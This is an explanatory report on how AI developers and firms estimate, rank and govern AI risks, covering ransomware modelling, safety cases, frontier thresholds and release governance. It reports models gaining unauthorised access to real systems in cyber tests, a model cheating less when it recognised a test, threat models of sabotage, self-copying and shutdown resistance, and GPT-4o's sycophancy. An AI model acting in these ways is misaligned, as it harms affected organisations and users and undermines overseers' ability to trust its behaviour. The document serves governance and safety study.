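This example uses invented numbers for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Fifty groups each make 20 attempts a year, for a total of 1,000. In each attempt, they have to get into the network (30% chance), run their program (50%), spread to other machines (40%) and lock the files (50%). Each chance applies only to attempts that got through the stage before. Multiplying them gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.03, so 3% of attempts succeed, or 30 a year. At $500,000 per successful attack, the expected annual loss is $15 million.

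Attackers sometimes have more than one way to complete a stage. If they can get in by tricking an employee, which works 20% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 12.5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.8 × 0.875), or 30%.

These numbers are baseline estimates of the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues base theirs on past attacks and have an expert check each scenario. To test this check, they sent one expert twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three.

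Suppose AI then allows each group 30 attempts a year and raises the chance of success to 40% at the first stage and 60% at the second. Now 4.8% of attempts succeed and the loss is $36 million. Each change is modest, but together they multiply the loss by 2.4. A company that judged each capability separately could easily miss the combined effect.

Every input also has a range. Suppose experts are 90% sure that each group makes between 10 and 40 attempts without AI, and 90% sure that an attack costs between $250,000 and $1 million. The two low ends together give a yearly loss of about $4 million, and the two high ends give about $60 million. Analysts get a more realistic range from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Because the two inputs are rarely both very low or both very high, about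 90% of the results would fall between $6 million and $40 million (assuming bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale).

That narrower range is justified only if the two errors are unrelated. An expert who underestimates criminals may well be too low on both attempts and damage. Murray and colleagues therefore take all the inputs for each run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stay together. They also warn that the method probably understates the total when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage. Cyberattacks can follow this pattern because they spread between connected systems, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out.

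In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. In seven, access to the best AI of the time raised the estimated risk. The estimates were much higher still for an AI that could reliably do every task in the two hacking benchmarks they used. AI systems have since become far better at hacking, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant now. All four factors contributed to the increase, and AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse.

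I would put more weight on the direction of these results than on their size.

Human experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against smaller companies, and nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part. For the other scenarios, a language model played five invented experts to estimate AI's effect, and one human expert checked the estimates for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans also disagreed most about quantities, and one estimated a quantity with AI at a third of its baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions for now, but hope publishing the numbers will let experts pinpoint where they disagree.

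### A written argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include evidence that nobody knows how to convert into a probability, and critics can see which claims to challenge. But if the conclusion depends on ten independent claims and the writers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To be 95% sure of the conclusion, they would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

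Anthropic tried out this kind of argument in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic's much longer *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, covers the period up to 15 July. It includes "Model 2", which staff use heavily and Anthropic has no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

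Anthropic considers three threat models, or broad accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. The first is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access inside an organisation might sabotage safety research or copy itself to outside computers. The second is automated research and development, which could advance technology, including AI itself, faster than people can manage. The third is help with chemical and biological weapons.

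The misalignment section has the most formal structure. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed critical reading, Anthropic divides the risk by whether the misalignment is already known and whether it would appear across many situations ("pervasive") or only in particular ones ("context-dependent"). For each kind, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the expected harm if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic fills in the formula with numbered claims stated in words.

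| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards limit a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low expected harm (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately built-in misalignment is low. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", supports most of the others. If a model can't hide what it is doing, the lack of any sign of serious misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, so the eight claims are not independent.

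Mowshowitz accepts several of the claims but thinks the arguments for them are weaker than they should be. He rejects Claim 6 because nobody is likely to have mitigated pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. He objects to Claim 7 because Anthropic explains how it has dealt with eight specific pathways to catastrophe, which is little evidence about pathways it didn't list.

Anthropic rates the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. As recently as 25 June, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the summary of a technical document on its Mythos 5 model to read "very low" instead of "low". According to a news story carried by Webull, the company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests, and believes its arguments would probably still support "very low". Mowshowitz disagrees, and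 his logic holds on one point. The overall risk includes the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which Claim 8 rates as "low", so the overall rating can't be lower than that. He also points out that the labels have no strict definitions, so it is hard to say how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence because its best task-based tests have saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. In one remaining test, models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the research organisation METR agreed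 that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also rates the risk of its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons as "low".

### How estimates mislead

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the cybersecurity tests that unsettled Anthropic's verdict. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the open internet. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, one model, Mythos 5, worked out that its next step would be a real attack if the environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

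The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in its test of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Anthropic observed this in an experiment described by Mowshowitz. It trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by almost any means, and the model often cheated on coding tasks. When the same tasks were presented as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less and often cited the test as the reason in its written reasoning. The version without this training showed no significant change. A developer relying on the labelled test would therefore have underestimated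 how much the trained model cheated. Mythos 5, by contrast, mistook a real setting for a test and did damage there.

Risk estimates can also depend on safeguards that are not running. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they were off for about 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, Anthropic had assumed the filters were on and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low". It raised the rating to "low" after finding the gap.

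Models and the products built around them can also change after testing. Mowshowitz notes that when Anthropic reviews a model before internal use, most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of it. If Fernhill later lets pupils upload photographs, its tests of written conversations won't show what the chatbot might do with a picture of a classmate.

### The Grok case

Something similar happened on the social network X in late 2025 and early 2026, when users could ask the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people and some used it to undress children in them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual abuse images of children at 23,000 or more. The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed the risks of these features before adding them.

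The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Article 34 also requires an assessment before a platform adds functions that are likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks.

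None of X's three annual risk reports mentions or assesses Grok as a risk. Vergnolle examined how the companies and the technology are connected and concluded that X should have included Grok, because it is either part of X's service or a related system. One of the reports also rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X's discussion of protecting minors mostly concerns age checks and children's access to the platform, and these measures would not protect a child whose photograph an adult uploads.

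As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case. It has gone further with TikTok, issuing preliminary findings on 6 November that the company had not adequately assessed how its recommendations draw users into harmful sequences of videos. X's reports, by contrast, contain no assessment of Grok.

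## How risks are ranked and thresholds set

Once Fernhill has estimated its risks, it must decide which to work on first and which would be bad enough to stop a release. Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a table that turns rough estimates of likelihood and severity into a score. The largest AI developers rely more on thresholds, levels of capability or risk that trigger a required response.

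### Risk matrices

Suppose Fernhill scores each risk from 1 to 3 for its probability over the coming year and from 1 to 3 for the number of people it would seriously harm, then multiplies the two scores. The table shows the result for each combination, with the range of expected harm (the probability times the number of people) in brackets.

| Probability | Below 10 people (1) | 10 to 100 people (2) | Above 100 people (3) |
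|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% (1) | 1 (under 1) | 2 (under 10) | 3 (no upper limit) |
| 10% to 50% (2) | 2 (under 5) | 4 (1 to 50) | 6 (over 10) |
| Above 50% (3) | 3 (under 10) | 6 (5 to 100) | 9 (over 50) |

Risk A has an 11% chance of harming 11 people, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Risk B has a 9% chance of harming 90 people, so it scores 1 × 2 = 2. Fernhill would deal with Risk A first, even though the expected number of people harmed is nearly seven times as high for Risk B (8.1, compared with 1.21 for Risk A).

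The score doesn't show where a risk lies within its band. Risk A barely clears two cut-offs, while Risk B falls one percentage point short of the 10% cut-off and is near the top of its severity band. The two cells' ranges of expected harm also overlap, because expected harm can be as low as 1 in Risk A's cell and almost 10 in Risk B's.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can also give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. Cox showed that when severity rises as probability falls, matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks often follow this pattern, ranging from frequent harms that affect a few people to unlikely catastrophes.

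A 1% chance of harming a million people, for instance, scores 3 on Fernhill's matrix, lower than Risk A's score, although the expected number of people harmed is 10,000. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* also warns that a qualitative ranking may hide the difference when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others.

Fernhill can't fix this just by colouring the bottom right-hand corner of its matrix red. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains when a matrix is consistent with the underlying numbers. One condition is that every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom category. The row for the lowest probabilities includes risks that have almost no chance of happening, so their expected harm is close to zero however many people they would affect.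 No cell in that row can therefore belong in the top category, which means a matrix that meets the condition can never give a rare catastrophe the highest priority.

A ranking of risks also doesn't show which efforts would reduce risk the most. Ziosi and colleagues describe one purpose of risk management as ranking these efforts, which requires knowing how much each would achieve. Suppose Fernhill could spend the same money either on removing Risk A or on cutting the probability of Risk B from 9% to 5%. The first option would prevent an expected 1.21 injuries and the second 3.6. But Risk B scores 2 on the matrix both before and after the cut, so the matrix shows no benefit from the option that prevents more injuries.

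Matrices still have practical advantages. They are quick to fill in, need little data and let a school governor see why one risk ranked above another. Julian Talbot, a risk practitioner, agrees with much of Cox's analysis but objects to treating it as a case against matrices in general. He argues that studying a poorly defined matrix without the information people put into it reveals little about how matrices perform in practice.

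The example above depends on precision that no company has, since nobody can tell a 9% risk from an 11% risk. But the matrix also discards the difference between 11 people and 90, which most experts could see.

Better scales reduce the problem. Fernhill could make each band five times as high as the one below it, as the UK's National Risk Register does for likelihood, and add the two scores instead of multiplying them. If every band has an upper and a lower limit, a risk that scores at least two points more than another always has the greater expected harm. Risks one point apart can still be ranked in the wrong order, but only if their expected harms differ by less than a factor of five. This matrix is good enough to sort a long list into risks that need a proper estimate and risks that can wait. Fernhill should use the estimates themselves for the final ranking.

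### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company needs a threshold to decide when to stop, because a ranking only orders risks. There are two main kinds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, such as a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

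Risk can rise without any change to a model's capabilities. If traffic to Fernhill's chatbot grows from 20,000 conversations a day to two million, the expected number of injuries rises a hundredfold, even though the chatbot's capabilities stay the same. That growth could cross a risk threshold but not a capability threshold.

Developers nevertheless mostly use capability thresholds for catastrophic risks, for some good reasons. They can test a model's capabilities before release, whereas a risk estimate also depends on attackers and defences that they know little about. Capability tests can also give early warning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. A less flattering reason is that a company using a capability threshold does not have to state how many deaths it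 would accept.

Tests give only an approximate indication of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI first runs automated tests, choosing in advance the score on each that would indicate the model may have crossed a threshold. It can follow these with slower work, such as laboratory studies or expert red teaming, and then makes a judgement based on all the evidence. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

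Capability thresholds can leave considerable room for interpretation. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, quotes Anthropic's admission that its thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Google DeepMind can also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level.

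For everyday harms, a risk threshold is more practical because they happen often enough to measure. Fernhill could decide to release its chatbot only if fewer than one in 10,000 crisis conversations contains a dangerous reply. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need 30,000 trials with no dangerous replies to support that claim at 95% confidence. With 2,000 crisis conversations a day, the threshold would still allow about 73 dangerous replies a year, a number Fernhill would have to defend to parents.

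### The EU Code's tiers

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice combines the two approaches. The developer defines a series of risk tiers for each of the four risks that every signatory must assess. It must base the tiers on measurable capabilities, and may also use the model's behavioural tendencies or estimates of the risk itself. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer always has another tier to monitor for.

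The developer then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must explain how the tiers lead to that decision, and it must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it has to act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it. METR (2025) turned these requirements into a template for a safety framework, with separate sections on deciding whether risks are acceptable and on estimating when models will reach higher tiers.

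The Code doesn't supply the cut-offs, so developers can define different tiers for the same danger if they can justify them.

### How three developers choose their risks

OpenAI has the most explicit selection rules. Since 15 April 2025 it has tracked a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
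- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even while developing it.

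Several serious risks don't meet OpenAI's criteria for full tracking. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a lower list, called Research Categories, partly because studying them fully requires classified information. The same list includes models that deliberately underperform in tests, undermine safeguards, or copy themselves and resist shutdown. OpenAI considers the threat models for self-replication too immature for full tracking. Requiring risks to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it can exclude a danger because the science is poor, even if the danger is large.

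OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole. A lack of tests can't have been the obstacle, because recent OpenAI models had already reached "medium" in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

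Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the changes for their clearer risk categories and attention to emerging threats, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the argument about persuasion unconvincing because the old framework's top level described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. He also argued that OpenAI is still responsible even if society needs to act. I find his objection convincing for that extreme case, which could plausibly meet the severity test, but much less so for ordinary political advertising.

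OpenAI's update to its framework is overdue by the company's own timeline. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rewrite was under way in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. As of early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published a successor to the April 2025 version.

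Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, uses a broader idea of catastrophe. It refers to harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", without specifying a number of deaths. The company leaves the criteria for choosing among such risks to its risk reports. The policy sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

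Cybersecurity has no threshold of its own, which Mowshowitz calls odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough to warrant one, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. OpenAI evidently disagrees with Anthropic about how severe cyberattacks could be.

Google DeepMind first identifies which of a wide range of possible risks could become significant or severe. It then traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets a "Critical Capability Level" for each, defined as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow that path. The company added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). In April 2026 it added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

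| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Critical level and lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No threshold | Included with chemical and biological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | No threshold | Critical level |
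| Automated AI research | High and Critical thresholds | Threshold | Two critical levels |
| Misaligned models | Several research categories | Threshold | Lower tracked level |
| Manipulation | Outside the framework | No threshold | Critical level, marked exploratory |

Google DeepMind shares part of OpenAI's reasoning about manipulation. It expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to have workable defences, but it concludes only that the risk doesn't justify very costly security for the model. It keeps its threshold for manipulation. It has also developed tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

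Even where all three companies track a risk, their cut-offs differ. For automated AI research, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. One of Google DeepMind's levels requires progress to accelerate "substantially" from historical rates. A model that tripled the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed test, although the two companies measure from different baselines.

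### When competitors affect the threshold

All three companies also take their rivals' actions into account. Google DeepMind may accept a risk partly because a similarly capable model with weak safeguards is already public, so its own release would add little risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

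Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development.

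That argument has some force, since the public is exposed to every company's models. But if developers measure themselves against one another, each can accept a little more risk while total risk keeps rising. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Limits shared by all the main developers would avoid this problem, if those developers could agree on how to measure capability.

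### Anthropic's revised thresholds

Anthropic revised two of its thresholds between its February and August 2026 risk reports. It changed the threshold for automated research on 2 April and again on 8 July, and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May.

The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, as The Next Web reported. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may significantly help the relevant threat actors but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic could easily have reached a different conclusion under the old wording.

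Anthropic says the revision follows the threat more closely. A shortage of experts may be the main barrier to a new weapon, and a vague word like "significantly" is hard to test. Mowshowitz accepts that a model substituting for experts is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about ignoring every other route. He also expects that any leading developer would change a threshold if a model that seemed harmless had technically crossed it. He thinks a company should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when a model is about to break it.

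A model can cross Anthropic's research threshold if the rate of progress doubles, AI is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, which is a ninefold improvement. Doubling that rate means making two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A model can also cross the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

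Under the July revision, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without the tools, but they keep it at ninefold. AI is responsible for most of the improvement, but the overall pace hasn't risen. Anthropic wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace suggests that the trend may continue. But that inference holds only while other factors keep slowing progress. If they stopped, the same tools could produce the acceleration that Anthropic is trying to detect.

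When one of Anthropic's models crosses this threshold, the company must obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers the model and has significant redactions. The threshold's wording therefore affects when outsiders get to check Anthropic's work. Anthropic publishes a log of every revision, which is more than many companies would do, but readers can't tell from the log whether its models had already crossed the old thresholds. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its assessment against both the old and new wording whenever it changes a threshold.

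### Rare catastrophes and common harms

Developers who set thresholds at thousands of deaths can be criticized for neglecting harms that are already happening. The chatbot in the earlier example contributes to one suicide a week, or 52 a year. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths a year, so the two risks are about the same size. Yet the attack meets OpenAI's severity criterion, while the suicides do not if deaths are counted yearly.

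Fernhill's matrix has the opposite bias. It multiplies probability by severity, so the suicides score 3 × 2 = 6 and the attack scores 1 × 3 = 3. A company could badly neglect catastrophes if it used only the matrix, or the suicides if it used only OpenAI's criteria.

The other criteria also favour new and sudden dangers. A chatbot that makes lonely teenagers more dependent on it over several months could do widespread damage, but the damage would be neither instantaneous nor clearly beyond remedy. Scams that AI makes somewhat cheaper may not count as "net new". These exclusions make sense in a policy about unprecedented threats, but they would be a poor basis for deciding which AI harms matter most.

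Developers reply that other policies cover harms below their thresholds. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work addresses many of the harms below it. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts, and Google DeepMind points to Google's broader responsibility practices.

Separate policies are reasonable because the two kinds of risk need different evidence. A company can count dangerous replies about self-harm and adjust its safeguards, but it can't wait for pandemics to happen to learn how to prevent them. However, a harm can lose protection when it moves from one policy to another. OpenAI's earlier framework barred the release of any model rated above "medium", including for persuasion. The current framework has no such limit on persuasion, and it doesn't set a rate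 of dangerous replies about self-harm that would stop a release.

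## Who decides on release and who is accountable

Fernhill plans to release its chatbot only if fewer than one in 10,000 crisis conversations contains a dangerous reply. This threshold offers pupils little protection if the person who judges whether the test results meet it wants to launch either way.

### The three-lines model

Banks and other large companies commonly divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The first line is the teams whose work creates a risk and who have to control it, such as the product team at Fernhill. The second line supports those teams, monitors them and challenges their judgement, which could be the job of a safety lead with no launch targets. The third line, internal audit, checks whether everyone else does what the company says they do, and reports to the board.

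The product team owns the risk because, if the safety lead owned it, the product team could treat dangerous replies as another department's problem. Internal auditors report to the board because they may have to criticise managers, which is hard to do when one of those managers sets their pay.

In a small company, the same people tend to build the safeguards and check them. If Fernhill's safety lead designs the filter herself, she later has to judge her own work. A company with thirty employees can't afford an audit department, but it can ask an outside firm or a director with no management role to check its release decisions once a year.

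### A release decision step by step

The product team submits a file with the exact versions of the model and the filter, the test results and a list of what was not tested. The safety lead checks the file and can object in writing. Her objection should stop the release until someone with authority answers it in writing, because otherwise she is only an adviser. The chief executive then signs. A single named signatory is easier to hold to account than a committee whose members each assume that the others read the file closely.

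Suppose Fernhill has run only 10,000 clean trials instead of the 30,000 it needs. By the 3/*n* rule, the true failure rate could be as high as three in 10,000, three times the threshold. The product team wants to launch before exam season anyway.

This is a request for an exception, and the chief executive should not grant it alone, since she is under the same pressure to launch. A board member could allow a release to a tenth of the pupils for 30 days while testing continues. That would mean about 200 crisis conversations a day and, at the highest plausible failure rate, 0.06 dangerous replies a day. The ordinary threshold would permit 0.2 a day across all pupils, so the limited release exposes pupils as a group to less danger, although each pupil in the trial may face more. The exception also needs an expiry date so that it does not become the new rule.

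Fernhill should keep the file, the objection and the answer to it, the signature, and the exception with its expiry date. It should also record which changes, such as a new model version, would reopen the decision. An auditor can then pick a release at random and check whether the approval came before the launch.

### What the EU Code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) makes developers of the most capable models allocate four responsibilities. It doesn't use the term "three lines" for them, but they match the three lines closely, with the board on top. A developer automatically satisfies this part of the Code if it does all of the following:

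- It makes the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks that those activities create.
- It gives at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, the job of supporting and monitoring that work. This person must not also run research or product development.
- It makes someone, such as a chief audit executive, responsible for assuring the board that the process is adequate, with support from internal audit or an equivalent.
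- It assigns oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body.

Developers can choose a different structure if it suits their organisation, and the Code mentions internal auditors only "if available". Smaller companies may give oversight mainly to one board member.

The Code also requires that the people who hold these responsibilities have adequate resources, including access to information and computing power. Computing power matters because a safety team can't run 30,000 trials if the product team has booked all the machines.

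The *Code of Practice* has looser record-keeping rules than Fernhill's procedure. Developers must keep track of key risk management decisions so that they can show them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. They need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when asked. An auditor would much rather have a record made on the day of the decision, because a later account can be influenced by how the decision turned out.

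### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of leaders from different departments. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, it explained that the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to deploy the model. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

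OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC accountable for compliance with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited accountable for compliance with the EU Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, but how well it can do so depends on what it learns from the people who build and test the models.

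At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer's role dates from the first version of the company's policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), experts draft a risk report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the two executives receive the report and the criticism. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that selects some of the directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

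| Role | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the evidence | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts and reviewers |
| Approves | Company leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversees | Safety and Security Committee; Irish board for EU purposes | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Can intervene | Committee can delay a release | Board and Trust must approve if the case relies on competitors' risks |
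| Checks compliance | Legal and compliance reviews | Internal reviews; outside review of procedures about once a year |

Executives ordinarily make the release decision at both companies. Neither company names a head of internal audit in the governance sections of these two documents, although both describe other reviews.

Anthropic's officer has an unusually broad job, which covers approving deployments, overseeing the policy's implementation, interpreting its wording and receiving reports of violations. When the officer rules that a requirement doesn't apply, outsiders may struggle to tell whether this is an interpretation of the policy or an exception to it. Anthropic can also depart from the safeguards it described in a risk report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. Since reports come out every three to six months, the public could learn of a departure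 months after it began.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has let the Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and has needed the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers.

A company can also respond to breaking its own rule by changing the rule. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. That may well be right, but readers can judge the argument only because Anthropic published the lapse along with the change.

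Executives can also stop releases that no threshold blocks. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had clarified in April that it could pause even when its policy didn't require it to.

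### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI approved an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the launch. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in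 real use.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it had no release test for sycophancy and had not told the testers to look for it. Its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

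The company launched the update because of positive signals from users, despite the testers' unease. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and the A/B test used the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people could do well in both training and the test. OpenAI believes that its training changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

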